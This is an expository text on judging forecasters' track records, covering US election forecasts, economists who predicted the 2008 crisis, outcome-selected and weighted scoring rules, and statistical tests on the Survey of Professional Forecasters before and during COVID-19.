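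State results may be more useful for exposing overconfidence. *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast*, a blog post about *The Economist*'s model, reports that in a test on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections, nearly 10% of state results fell outside the model's 95% intervals. That is about 14 misses out of 150, where 7 or 8 were expected. If ρ = 0.5, the 150 results carry only as much information as about 6 independent ones, and the excess could easily be luck. But some misses favoured Democrats and others Republicans, which suggests that they did not all come from one shared error.

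### Polls and economic fundamentals

Forecasters have used two main methods. Poll-based forecasters combine polls, often up to the day before the vote. Others use what political scientists call fundamentals, such as economic growth and the record of the party in power, and publish weeks or months ahead. Silver argued in 2012 that models based on fundamentals had failed. Grimmer and colleagues updated the comparison, taking the average of all the published fundamentals forecasts in each year and setting it against individual poll-based forecasters. Their figures give these errors, in percentage points of the vote for the two main parties:

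| Election | Average fundamentals forecast | Poll-based forecasters, mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.07 | 0.25 |
| 2012 | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| 2016 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 2020 | 0.09 | 1.40 |

Polls were more accurate than fundamentals in 2008 and 2012 but less accurate in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.9 points for polls and 1.0 for fundamentals. Someone who chose polls after 2012 because of their better record would have had the less accurate method for the next two elections.

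The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because in 2016 the fundamentals-based forecasts were closer by only about a quarter of a point. Most of the contrast comes from 2008 and 2020. The comparison also favors the fundamentals-based forecasts, because averaging 10 or more of them cancels some of their individual errors, and nobody averaged the poll-based forecasts in the same way. But the poll-based forecasters had weeks or months of extra information, and over the four elections they were closer by only about a tenth of a point.

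Polls erred in the same direction in all three presidential elections after 2012. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), from AAPOR, the main professional association of American pollsters, found that they overstated Democratic margins by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. In the 2018 and 2022 midterms, the average bias was under one point. Trump was on the ballot in all three presidential elections and neither midterm. Since the 1930s, polls have underestimated each party about equally often, and they have rarely erred in the same direction in more than two presidential elections in a row.

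A steady bias like this can make pollsters look more skilled than they are. Pollsters affiliated with the Republican Party were slightly more accurate than others in 2024, but AAPOR suggests that they may just tend to publish numbers that favour Republicans in most elections. If so, they will look accurate when the average poll leans Democratic and inaccurate when it doesn't, and their record from 2016 to 2024 would show three successes that all came from the same habit.

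The 2024 results did not settle which method is better. Polls were more accurate than in the previous two elections, with an average error of 3.3 points on the margin between the candidates, down from 5.3 in 2020. Some fundamentals models were even more accurate. Mongrain and Stegmaier, in *The 2024 US Presidential Election Forecasts*, report that one state-level model based on politics and the economy predicted the exact electoral vote, 312 for Trump and 226 for Harris. ECU's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* (2024), a university department's announcement about its own professor, promotes a forecast that Harris would get 49.1% of the two-party vote. She got 49.19%. This was the closest of the academic forecasts published in the same journal, but one of them had to be closest, and nobody could have known beforehand which it would be.

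### Whether significance is the right standard

Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who has built forecasting models for *The Economist*, accepts much of this but thinks the claim about coin-flippers goes too far. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he objects that the calculation counts only who won, although forecasters also predict the margin. Models based on fundamentals correctly put the Republicans well ahead in 1984 and 1988 and the Democrats ahead in 1992 and 1996, and nobody who followed those elections would have given the two parties even chances.

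Judging forecasters only by whether they picked the winner also makes some records look more impressive than they are. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) discusses the "13 keys to the presidency", a checklist by the historian Allan Lichtman that supposedly picked every winner for several decades. Landslides such as 1964 and 1984 were easy to call, and elections as close as 1960 and 2000 came down to luck, so few of those correct calls are good evidence that the method works. Lichtman wrongly predicted a Harris win in 2024.

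A rough calculation shows how much it helps to score forecasts on vote margins. Suppose that a forecaster's errors in the vote share have a standard deviation of 2 points, while the results themselves vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then after four elections the forecaster has about a 95% chance of having beaten someone who always predicts a tie. Against a rival whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, reaching a 95% chance takes about 18 elections, or 72 years. So Gelman is right that forecasts beat coin flips, at least when elections aren't all close. Grimmer and colleagues are also right, as Gelman concedes, that results cannot rank serious forecasters within a useful time.

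A single surprising result can still discredit an extreme forecast. In 2016 FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about a 30% chance and the *New York Times* gave him 15%, while some forecasters gave Hillary Clinton 99%. Gelman (2024) argues in *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?* that Trump's win rules out the 99% forecasts but tells us little about the other two. His win was twice as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the newspaper's, which is weak evidence, but 30 times as probable as under a forecast of 1%. If Clinton had won, though, the result would have been only 1.4 times as probable under the 99% forecast as under FiveThirtyEight's 70%, so an overconfident forecaster can go through several elections without being detected.

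Election forecasts can be useful even if nobody can say which is best. Gelman argues that they help political scientists understand elections, and that people will combine polls in some way regardless, so it is better to do it well. Forecasts can also discourage overreaction. Gelman's rule of thumb is that a change of 10 percentage points in a candidate's chance of winning corresponds to a swing of only 0.4 points in the national vote, which is less than polls can measure. These uses don't justify claims of superior skill, which Grimmer and colleagues set out to challenge.

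The mathematician Jay Daigle argues against requiring election forecasters to pass a significance test. Daigle (2024), in *Election predictions can't be proven*, agrees that it would take nearly a hundred years for 75% accuracy to pass one. But scientists require that much evidence because other research will build on their findings, and most decisions have to be made sooner. Investors, for example, have to choose companies before they know which ones will succeed. Daigle is right about this, because a record that fails the test is still evidence.

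But Daigle's argument doesn't make the record any stronger. Three correct calls out of four are only 1.7 times as likely from a 75% forecaster as from a coin-flipper. Almost all the reason to believe such a forecaster must come from other evidence, and Daigle suggests forecasts of congressional races and the assumptions behind the model.

There are many congressional races, but they are a poor substitute for presidential elections when judging presidential forecasters. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill in forecasting them carries over to presidential elections. The polling record supports this doubt, since polls were nearly unbiased in two midterms but well off in the presidential years around them. In 2024, Split Ticket called 427 of 435 House races correctly, many of them in safe seats, but it expected Harris to win the national vote by 2.1 points and she lost it by about 1.6.

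Checking a model's assumptions is more promising because it can be done before any votes are counted. In 2020, Gelman and colleagues noticed that FiveThirtyEight's model gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the election even if he won California, one of the most Democratic states. A swing big enough to win him California would almost certainly have won him the country, so the model's correlations between states were probably too low. They had found a fault in their own model for *The Economist* in the same way. It gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which seemed too confident, and when they investigated they found bugs in the code. Fixing the bugs lowered the figure to 98%.

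## Economists who predicted a crisis

Decades can pass between financial crises, so an economist who predicted the last one may have no comparable forecast on record. Yet people often treat that one prediction as proof of insight. In 2006 Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust, a jump in oil prices and a severe recession. In the newspaper article *That guy who called the big one?*, Keohane (2011) recounts that people first dismissed the speech as the work of a crank. After the crisis Roubini advised heads of state and became known as "Dr. Doom".

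A correct prediction is weaker evidence of skill when more unskilled forecasters would also have made it. Suppose that none of 100 economists has any forecasting skill, but 10 predict a crash every year and the other 90 each have a 5% chance of predicting one in any given year. When a crash comes, all 10 alarmists will have predicted it, along with an average of 4.5 of the others. The alarmists are 10% of the profession but 10/14.5, or about 69%, of those who predicted the crash. Requiring two correct predictions raises their share to about 98%, because on average only 0.2 of the other 90 economists would predict both crashes.

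Alarmists, who predict a crash every year, outscore other economists in crash years but do much worse over their full record. If crashes happen in one year out of ten, and a prediction counts as a probability of 100% and silence as 0%, the alarmists have an average Brier score of 0 in crash years and the others 0.95 (lower is better). Over all years, the alarmists score 0.90 and the others 0.14.

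### Overreacting to signals

Few economists predict a crash every year, but reacting more strongly to evidence than others do is enough to produce the same effect. The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed this with a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). According to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's business school, NYU Stern, forecasters who use all the available information rarely predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare. Those who overreact to signals predict them more often.

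A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose next year's inflation differs from its usual level by Y, which follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasters see the same signal S, which is Y plus independent noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation in S is noise, so the best forecast is S/2. A careful forecaster reports S/2, while an overreacting forecaster ignores the noise and reports S. An outcome or forecast is extreme if it is more than 2 above the usual level. Outcomes are extreme about 2.3% of the time.

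| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of extreme outcomes that the forecaster called | 6% | 64% |
| Share of extreme forecasts that came true | 61% | 18% |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts ten times as many extreme outcomes as the careful one, despite making worse forecasts overall. Judging forecasters by how many extreme outcomes they predicted therefore favors the overreacting one. Checking what share of their extreme forecasts came true would favor the careful one, but that forecaster makes an extreme forecast only about once in 400 attempts, so a short record would probably contain none.

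### The Wall Street Journal survey

Denrell and Fang tested their model on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about 50 economists, using forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005. Keohane reports that they counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average forecast. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell says that the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six in all, had the worst overall accuracy. This analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Across all the forecasters, the correlation between the rate of correct extreme calls and the average error was 0.53, according to a critical post on the finance blog Daily Speculations.

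Sung Won Sohn, then the chief executive of a bank holding company, is the study's best-known example. He visited a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, concluded that people had money to spend, and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005. Most economists expected inflation to fall. Sohn was right and finished first in the survey, but he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings. The researchers chose this single case because it fits their argument, so the group-wide correlation is better evidence.

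Two laboratory experiments gave results consistent with the model. Denrell says that people who made wild but successful predictions were on average the worst predictors, and that others remembered them for their successful predictions. Denrell also says that television rewards outrageous predictions whether or not they come true. The researchers used the newspaper survey partly because its participants had no such incentive to exaggerate.

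*Daily Speculations* objects that three years of data are too few, and this is a serious objection. The economists were all forecasting the same few outcomes, so the data contain far fewer independent questions than forecasts. A correlation of 0.53 among 50 people would rarely arise by chance if their results were independent, but different forecasting habits might have done better in another three years. The sample also contains no financial crisis or recession. From mid-2003 to mid-2004 the US central bank held its main interest rate at about 1%, so a forecast only 0.2 percentage points away from an average forecast of 1% would have counted as extreme. The study measures how well people predicted departures from the consensus, most of which were much milder than a crash.

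The blog also objects that the correlation is built into the measure, because economists who often stray far from the average forecast tend to have both large errors and more extreme hits. That is true, and Denrell and Fang offer the same explanation. The result is still useful as a warning against treating the hits as a sign of accuracy.

Evidence from a much longer period supports the same conclusion. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which covered more than 80,000 predictions over two decades, found that the experts most in demand made bolder and less accurate predictions. But neither study shows that everyone who calls a crisis is a poor forecaster. Denrell goes too far in saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. How strongly they signal competence depends on how many competent forecasters make bold predictions, which may vary by field.

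### The forecaster's dilemma

If people judge forecasters only after extreme events, forecasters do best by always predicting disaster, even if their forecasts are poor in ordinary times. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with the 2008 financial crisis and the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public about the earthquake. The country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

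The paper demonstrates this with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run average and always says 0. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but deliberately adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over 10,000 outcomes their mean squared errors were:

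| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's overall error is ten times the perfect forecaster's, yet the extremist has the smaller error on the highest outcomes. An outcome in the top 5% is usually there partly because its unpredictable part was large. These outcomes average about 2.1, and on average only a third of that is predictable. The perfect forecasts for them therefore average about 0.7, which is 1.4 too low, while the extremist's average about 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high. Judging forecasters on the highest outcomes therefore favours those whose forecasts are too high.

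Judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes is most misleading where outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made outcomes predictable enough, the perfect forecaster won even on the extreme ones. They say the problem is likely to be serious in economics and earthquake forecasting, where predictions are weak.

Selection by outcome also stops proper scoring rules from rewarding honesty. For someone who believes a crash has probability p but says q, the expected Brier score is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², and the second term comes from the calm years. If evaluators look only at crash years, that term disappears. The remaining term, p(1−q)², is lowest at q = 1, so the best strategy is to predict a crash with certainty whatever one believes. Paying some attention to calm years reduces this incentive without removing it. If calm years count w times as much as crash years, the best report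 is

q = p / (p + w(1−p)).

If evaluators multiply a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by multiplying each of their true probabilities by the weight for that outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, someone who believes the chance of a crash is 10%, and whose forecasts get a tenth as much attention in calm years as in crash years, scores best by saying 53%. The same rule applies to forecasts of quantities such as inflation.

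Selecting by forecast avoids this bias. In the simulation, outcomes average 1 when the perfect forecaster predicts 1 and also when the extremist predicts 3.5, which reveals the extremist's average error of 2.5. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the difference with supermarket sales. A sensible forecast of how many units of an item will sell today is always above zero, so even an ideal forecaster over-forecasts every item that sells nothing. This does not mean the forecaster is too optimistic about unpopular items. If items with a forecast of 5 sell about 5 units on average, and likewise for other forecasts, the forecasts are calibrated.

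Tichy applies the same test to predictions of financial crises. In the example of 100 economists, a crash follows the alarmists' predictions only 10% of the time, although they effectively predicted a crash with 100% certainty.

### Scores that emphasise extreme events

People who fear recessions have good reason to care more about forecasts of recessions than about forecasts of ordinary growth. Weighted scoring rules allow for this without giving up propriety. Lerch and colleagues concentrate on a score that statisticians call the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

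∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome of z or lower, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. For any one value of z, the squared term is the Brier score on the question "Will the outcome be z or lower?" The integral adds up these scores for all values of z, weighted by w(z). To emphasise recessions, an evaluator can set w to 1 for growth rates of 0.1% or lower and to 0 for higher ones.

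The score includes every quarter because the weight depends on the question, not on what happened. Someone who gave a high probability to a recession therefore gets a worse score whenever growth turns out to be healthy. In the simulation, with all the weight on values above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

Lerch and colleagues also tried the score on real forecasts. They took four statistical models of US output growth and inflation and compared their forecasts for the period from early 1985 to mid-2011. Two of the models forecast each variable from its own past, and the other two also used unemployment, interest rates and the other variable. One model of each kind was fixed in form, while the other let its parameters and its degree of uncertainty change over time. These are the scores for growth in the current quarter, where lower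 is better:

| Model | All quarters, unweighted | Only quarters with growth below 0.1% | All quarters, weighted toward low growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, fixed | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 |
| Own past, changing | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 |
| Four variables, fixed | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 |
| Four variables, changing | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 |

The changing model that used only a variable's own past was best over all quarters, and also when the weights emphasised low growth. In the weak quarters alone it was slightly worse than the fixed version, and the gap was wider for forecasts a year ahead, at 0.970 against 0.870. The middle column is poor evidence either way, because with real data nobody knows which model is truly best, and the weak quarters were only about a tenth of the sample and came from a few recessions. The inflation results are a clearer warning. In quarters of high inflation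 alone, all four models appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible because forecasts for the current quarter used more recent information.

Weighted scores need a lot of data. Lerch and colleagues found in simulations that weighting did not reliably raise the power of tests of whether two forecasts were equally good, even in a setting they had designed to favour it. The Neyman-Pearson lemma partly explains this. When one of two fully specified distributions is the true one, the most powerful test adds up the differences between their log scores on all the data, without weights. Weights that ignore ordinary outcomes discard some of that information. In the comparison of US growth and inflation forecasts, differences between models were generally less significant with weights than without.

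Weighting can even favour the wrong forecaster if the evaluator sets the threshold above every outcome in the sample. The score then depends only on how much probability each forecaster gave to outcomes above the threshold, and whoever gave less wins, even if such outcomes are more common than either forecaster believed.

Later work is more optimistic. In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, de Punder, Diks and colleagues treat all outcomes outside the region of interest as a single category and apply an ordinary proper score. The University of Amsterdam's *Study by ASE researchers accepted in leading journal* (2026), an announcement about the same work, reports that this gives the most powerful test for certain hypotheses, and higher power in applications to finance, inflation and climate. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because the ordinary log score uses differences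 between forecasters both inside and outside the region, while a question about the region alone calls for a test that excludes differences outside it.

Weather forecasters can use weighted scores more easily than economists because they get new outcomes every day at many places. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) mentions a comparison in which human meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated forecasts did, as measured by a weighted score. Economic crises are rare, and no score can make up for the missing outcomes. By the power formula used earlier, if crashes have a 10% chance each year, it takes about 280 years to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 10% from one who always says 20%. It takes about 18 years if the second forecaster always says 50%, and only a few if they always say 100%. Full records can therefore identify crude alarmists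 quickly but can't distinguish serious forecasters who disagree moderately about the risk.

### Recognising a sound model

Some people who call a crisis have understood what is about to go wrong. Suppose the 100 economists in the example include 10 permanent alarmists, as before, and 5 with a sound model that warns of half of all crashes and gives a false alarm in 5% of calm years. The other 85 predict a crash in 5% of years at random. When a crash comes, the people who called it will include on average 10 alarmists, 2.5 economists with the sound model and 4.25 lucky guessers. A correct call therefore raises the chance that someone has the sound model from 5% to about 15%, and the chance that they are an alarmist from 10% to about 60%.

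Checking forecasts from calm years rules out economists who always predict a crisis. Among those who predicted the crash but had not predicted one in at least one calm year, 37% have a sound model and the rest were lucky. Among those who also predicted a second crash, the share with a sound model rises to 85%. Two correct predictions are therefore strong evidence of a sound model if the forecaster has a record of not raising false alarms, but almost no evidence without that record. The percentages depend on assumed numbers, particularly the share of economists who have a sound model to begin with, which nobody knows.

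Real alarmists are harder to identify, because many of them give no date. "A crash is coming" can never turn out false, so it should not count as a forecast. A useful record contains dated forecasts with probabilities, written down before the outcome, for calm years as well as bad ones. Someone with a sound model of housing debt should give a low chance of a crash when debt is low, raise it as debt builds up, and lower it again when the danger has passed, whereas a permanent alarmist's probability stays high throughout.

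The details of a forecast can provide evidence of skill sooner than a second crisis would. An economist who expects bad mortgages to cause a crash can also make predictions about default rates, house prices in particular cities and losses at particular banks, many of which can be checked within months. These outcomes all depend on the same housing bust, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than their number suggests, but they can show whether the crash happened the way the economist described. Someone who predicts a crash every year for a different reason will seldom get the details right.

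By these standards, Roubini's record is hard to judge from press coverage. His 2006 warning was specific, naming a housing bust as well as a recession. But Keohane cites three later predictions that failed. In October 2008 Roubini predicted that the government would have to close the markets for a week or two, which did not happen. In January 2009 he predicted that oil would stay below $40 all year, and it ended the year near $80. In March 2009 he predicted that the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, would fall below 600 that year, and it finished above 1,115.

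Keohane takes these misses as a sign that Roubini's foresight may be no better than average. But selecting forecasts because they failed biases the judgement, just as selecting one because it succeeded does. All three misses came within about six months and expressed the same view, that the crisis would get worse, so they are closer to one error than to three. They fit an economist who understood the housing market but misjudged the recovery as well as they fit a permanent pessimist. A complete list of his dated forecasts, including those from before 2006, would be much better evidence. Complete lists would also be better evidence about people who predicted rapid AI progress early, whose successes also attracted attention only afterwards.

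## Professional forecasters of US output before and during COVID-19

The Survey of Professional Forecasters provides a complete, dated record of economists' forecasts, which press coverage of Roubini does not. The survey has run every quarter since 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. About 40 people, most of them from business, forecast US output, inflation and other quantities. They are anonymous, but each has an identifying number, so researchers can follow the same person for years. The record covers both the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, so researchers can see how a short abnormal period affects comparisons between forecasters.

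### A larger lead that stopped being significant

Economists often compare forecasters with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. It starts from the score difference in each quarter, usually one forecaster's squared error minus the other's. The test statistic is the average score difference divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / (σ̂/√T).

Here d̄ is the average difference over T quarters, and σ̂² estimates the variance of the differences, allowing for correlation between neighbouring quarters. If the two forecasters are equally good, the statistic usually lies between about −2 and 2.

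Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, applied the test to the survey's median forecast of growth in nominal GDP, the value of US output at current prices. They used the forecast for the current quarter, which participants make about halfway through it. The baseline forecast was that output would stay at the previous quarter's level. This is a deliberately weak baseline, because real growth and inflation push nominal output up in almost every quarter, and any sensible test ought to prefer the survey. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors in percentage points, and negative statistics favour the survey:

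| Period | Survey's error | Baseline's error | Ratio | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2019 (80 quarters) | 0.608 | 1.289 | 0.47 | −5.76 |
| 2000 to September 2020 (83 quarters) | 0.769 | 1.941 | 0.40 | −1.75 |

A test statistic above about 2.25 or below about -2.25 is significant at the 5% level. Up to 2019, the survey's forecasts were significantly more accurate than the benchmark's. Their advantage was much larger in the first three quarters of 2020, which improved the survey's error ratio, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

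The statistic fell because the standard error of the survey's lead grew faster than the lead itself. Squaring the errors in the table shows that the average lead in squared error rose by a factor of about 2.5, from 1.29 to 3.18. The standard error, which is the lead divided by its statistic, rose by a factor of about eight, from 0.22 to 1.81. The three quarters of 2020 supplied roughly 160 of the 264 points that the survey gained on the baseline over the whole period.

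A simplified case shows why the standard error grows so fast. Suppose the score difference is D in one of T quarters and zero in the rest. The average difference is D/T. The variance of the differences is about D²/T, so the standard error of the average is about √(D²/T²), or D/T. The statistic is the average divided by its standard error, so it is about 1 however large D is.

Iacone and colleagues prove more generally that the statistic tends to 1 or −1 as one isolated difference grows large, even if the same forecaster was also steadily better in all the other quarters. The absolute value of the survey's statistic stayed above 1 because the ordinary quarters still supplied about two-fifths of the survey's total lead.

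One difference can dominate a forecasting record when it is much larger than the effect of luck in the other quarters. Over the 80 ordinary quarters, luck typically moved the total lead by about 18 points (the standard error of 0.22 multiplied by 80). A single quarter of 2020 contributed about 97 points, while the largest difference in the previous 20 years was about 6. Iacone and colleagues expect the 2008 crisis to have had a milder effect because the shock was smaller. Records with thousands of daily observations, as in financial markets, would need a far bigger shock to produce the same problem.

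They also simulated 10,000 records with a steady lead about as large as the survey's real one, except in the last three quarters, when the lead was much larger. The test found the lead significant in only 0.5% of these records. In similar simulations without the crisis quarters, it found the lead significant every time. A forecaster who is better in calm quarters and even better in a crisis can therefore fail the test almost every time.

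Some of this caution is reasonable, because one pandemic is not enough to tell how much the survey's lead would vary from crisis to crisis. But that uncertainty is not a reason to discount the evidence from the 80 ordinary quarters before it.

The forecasters' large lead over the baseline in 2020 was also due in large part to timing. Clements (2024), in *Survey respondents' inflation forecasts and the COVID period*, points out that lockdowns left survey participants in little doubt that something was happening. By the middle of the second quarter they could see that output was collapsing, while the baseline was still calculated as if nothing had changed. Their lead shows that they noticed the shock, which is much easier than foreseeing it.

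### Measuring performance over shorter stretches

The Diebold-Mariano test averages over the whole record, so it can miss a lead that changes hands. If one forecaster is ahead by 1 point a quarter for ten years and behind by 1 point for the next ten, the average is zero. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi designed the fluctuation test for such cases in 2010. It works as follows:

1. Compute the score difference for every quarter, as before.
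2. Choose a window, for example 30% of the record, which is 24 quarters out of 80.
3. Slide the window along the record one quarter at a time. At each position, add up the differences inside it and divide by σ̂√k, where k is the number of quarters in the window and σ̂ comes from the whole record.
4. Take the largest of these values, ignoring signs, and compare it with a critical value from simulations.

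The critical value is about 3.0 for a 30% window and 3.4 for a 10% window. These are higher than the usual 2 because, with so many windows, one will often look impressive by luck. A plot of the test statistic across windows also shows when each forecaster was ahead.

Rossi (2021) argues in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that such local measures are more appropriate than averages because forecasting performance often changes over time. Most models that had predicted stock returns well, especially during the oil shocks of the early 1970s, later did worse than forecasting the historical average. The economic indicators that would have helped to forecast the recession of 2007 to 2009 were not the ones that helped in normal times.

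The Federal Reserve and the survey's participants both forecast output growth fairly well from 2003 to 2007. Both then badly underestimated the recession, though the Federal Reserve's error was smaller. The Federal Reserve went on to overestimate the recovery by more than the survey's participants did. Which of them looks better around the crisis therefore depends on whether the comparison stops at the bottom of the recession or continues into the recovery.

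Changes in how predictable the economy is can also change the value of expertise. Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse (2021), in *Robust inference under time-varying volatility*, compared the survey with simple forecasts from 1969 to 2017. The survey was better in the early years, but its advantage shrank during the 1980s, when the economy became much steadier, and from the middle of that decade the two were about equally accurate. An average over the whole period would credit today's forecasters with an advantage that their predecessors earned in more turbulent years. (The survey's decisive win from 2000 to 2019 doesn't contradict this, probably because the baseline in that comparison ignored growth and inflation altogether.)

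The fluctuation test handles a slow change like this one better than a sudden shock. Because σ̂ comes from the whole record, the three quarters of 2020 raise the standard error for every window, including those that ended years earlier. When Iacone and colleagues added 2020, the survey's strongest result with a 30% window weakened from −5.41 to −2.38 and was no longer significant. With a 10% window, it weakened from −4.80 to −3.72 but stayed significant, because three quarters make up a large part of an eight-quarter window. But very short windows can produce misleading error rates in records of this length.

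For brief shocks, Iacone and colleagues recommend a simpler check of whether the largest score difference falls during the shock. If nothing has changed, the largest of the 83 differences is equally likely to come from any quarter, so it has a 3/83, or 3.6%, chance of coming from the last three. The largest did come from 2020, and it was about 16 times the previous record. This shows that the gap between the survey and the baseline changed abruptly, but not which of them forecasts better overall.

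### Whether to leave the crisis out

Iacone and colleagues advise evaluators not to pool the whole record and to leave out short periods of extreme instability. This is good advice for judging whether the survey beats the baseline in an ordinary quarter, for which the relevant statistic is −5.76. But following it would exclude the quarters that matter most to someone choosing an adviser for the next crisis.

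Dropping quarters because their outcomes were extreme also selects by outcome, as does judging economists only by whether they predicted a crash. An evaluator can avoid this by defining the abnormal period from what people knew when they made their forecasts. For example, the evaluator could count quarters as abnormal because of lockdowns, starting with the second quarter of 2020, but not because output fell by more than 5%. The evaluator can then report results for the normal and abnormal periods separately instead of discarding one.

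An example shows why both numbers matter. Suppose a forecaster's Brier score is on average 0.04 better than the baseline's in abnormal times and 0.02 worse in normal times. If a share *a* of the questions comes from abnormal times, the forecaster's average lead is

0.04a − 0.02(1 − a) = 0.06a − 0.02,

which is positive only if *a* is more than one third.

| Share of questions from abnormal times | Average lead over the baseline |
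|---|---|
| 0% | −0.020 |
| 10% | −0.014 |
| 33% | 0 |
| 50% | +0.010 |
| 100% | +0.040 |

The table applies to past records as well as to future forecasts. Over a three-year record from a pandemic, this forecaster would lead the baseline by 0.04. If only a tenth of the following years were abnormal, anyone who relied on the forecaster would do worse than the baseline by 0.014 per question. A pooled record is an accurate guide to future performance only if the future has the same mix of normal and abnormal years as the past.

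A track record from only the abnormal years shows that the forecaster leads by 0.04 in such years, but not how they do in normal ones. If they trail by 0.01 in normal years, they are worth following when more than 20% of future years are abnormal. That threshold rises to 50% if they trail by 0.04, and to 75% if they trail by 0.12. If they also lead in normal years, they are always worth following.

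People who can tell whether times are normal or abnormal do better to follow the forecaster in abnormal times and the baseline in normal ones. If a third of the future is abnormal, this beats the baseline by about 0.013 per question, while always following the forecaster gains nothing. The pandemic was easy to recognise, but ordinary recessions are often hard to identify when they begin. *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence* describes a test for forecasters whose relative performance switches when conditions cross a threshold, which the evaluator does not need to know beforehand. Such a test still needs outcomes from both sides of the threshold, and the abnormal side may contain only one or two events.

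### Whether individual rankings last

The survey's median combines forecasts from dozens of people. Choosing an individual adviser requires evidence that some of these forecasters are reliably better than others, and economists disagree about how much such evidence the survey provides.

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, studied 309 participants' forecasts of output and inflation from 1968 to 2009. They divided each squared error by the average squared error of everyone who forecast that quarter, so that forecasters weren't penalized for taking part in difficult periods. To see what luck alone would produce, they randomly reassigned each quarter's forecasts among the participants 1,000 times.

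Among people with at least ten forecasts, the best forecaster of current-quarter output had an average relative error of 0.32, where 1 is typical. The best forecaster in the reshuffled data usually scored between 0.26 and 0.48, so this score could easily have been luck. The best scores for current-quarter inflation and year-ahead output were slightly better than luck would explain. The worst forecasters were much worse than luck would explain, with a worst relative error of 6.7 for current-quarter output, compared with 2.0 to 3.4 in the reshuffled data. After removing the worst fifth, the researchers found very little evidence of differences among the rest. The results were similar before and after 1985, although the economy was much less stable in the earlier period.

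This method works better for identifying bad forecasters than good ones. Participants made about 20 forecasts on average, and the power formula suggests that records this short would reveal only very large differences in skill.

Hounyo and Lahiri (2023) replied in a paper with the same title, *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, and reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They used a different resampling method, which allows for errors correlated between forecasters and over time, and found convincing evidence that some forecasters are better than others.

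There is reason to doubt that result. When Rich and Tracy (2024) applied the same method to a similar survey by the European Central Bank in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, forecasters at every rank did better than the simulations. For output growth a year ahead, even the worst forecaster had a relative error of 1.55, compared with a simulated range of 2.71 to 4.21. Relative errors average about 1 by construction, so a whole panel cannot be better than its own average. The simulated scores therefore look too high to show what luck alone would produce, which makes the comparison weak evidence of differences in skill.

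A more direct approach is to check whether the same people stay ahead. In *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement*, Clements (2022) compared the accuracy rankings of the 50 most frequent participants in the US survey across the two halves of 1990 to 2017. The second half includes the 2008 crisis. For current-quarter forecasts of output, consumption and investment, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.25 using raw errors, which was not significant. It rose to 0.52 when Clements adjusted each error for how badly everyone else had done on the same question.

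The raw figure is lower because forecasters who skipped a few surveys around 2008 avoided some of the largest errors in the period. Bland (2026) proposes a statistical model for this problem, in which forecasting difficulty varies over time and forecasters enter and leave the panel.

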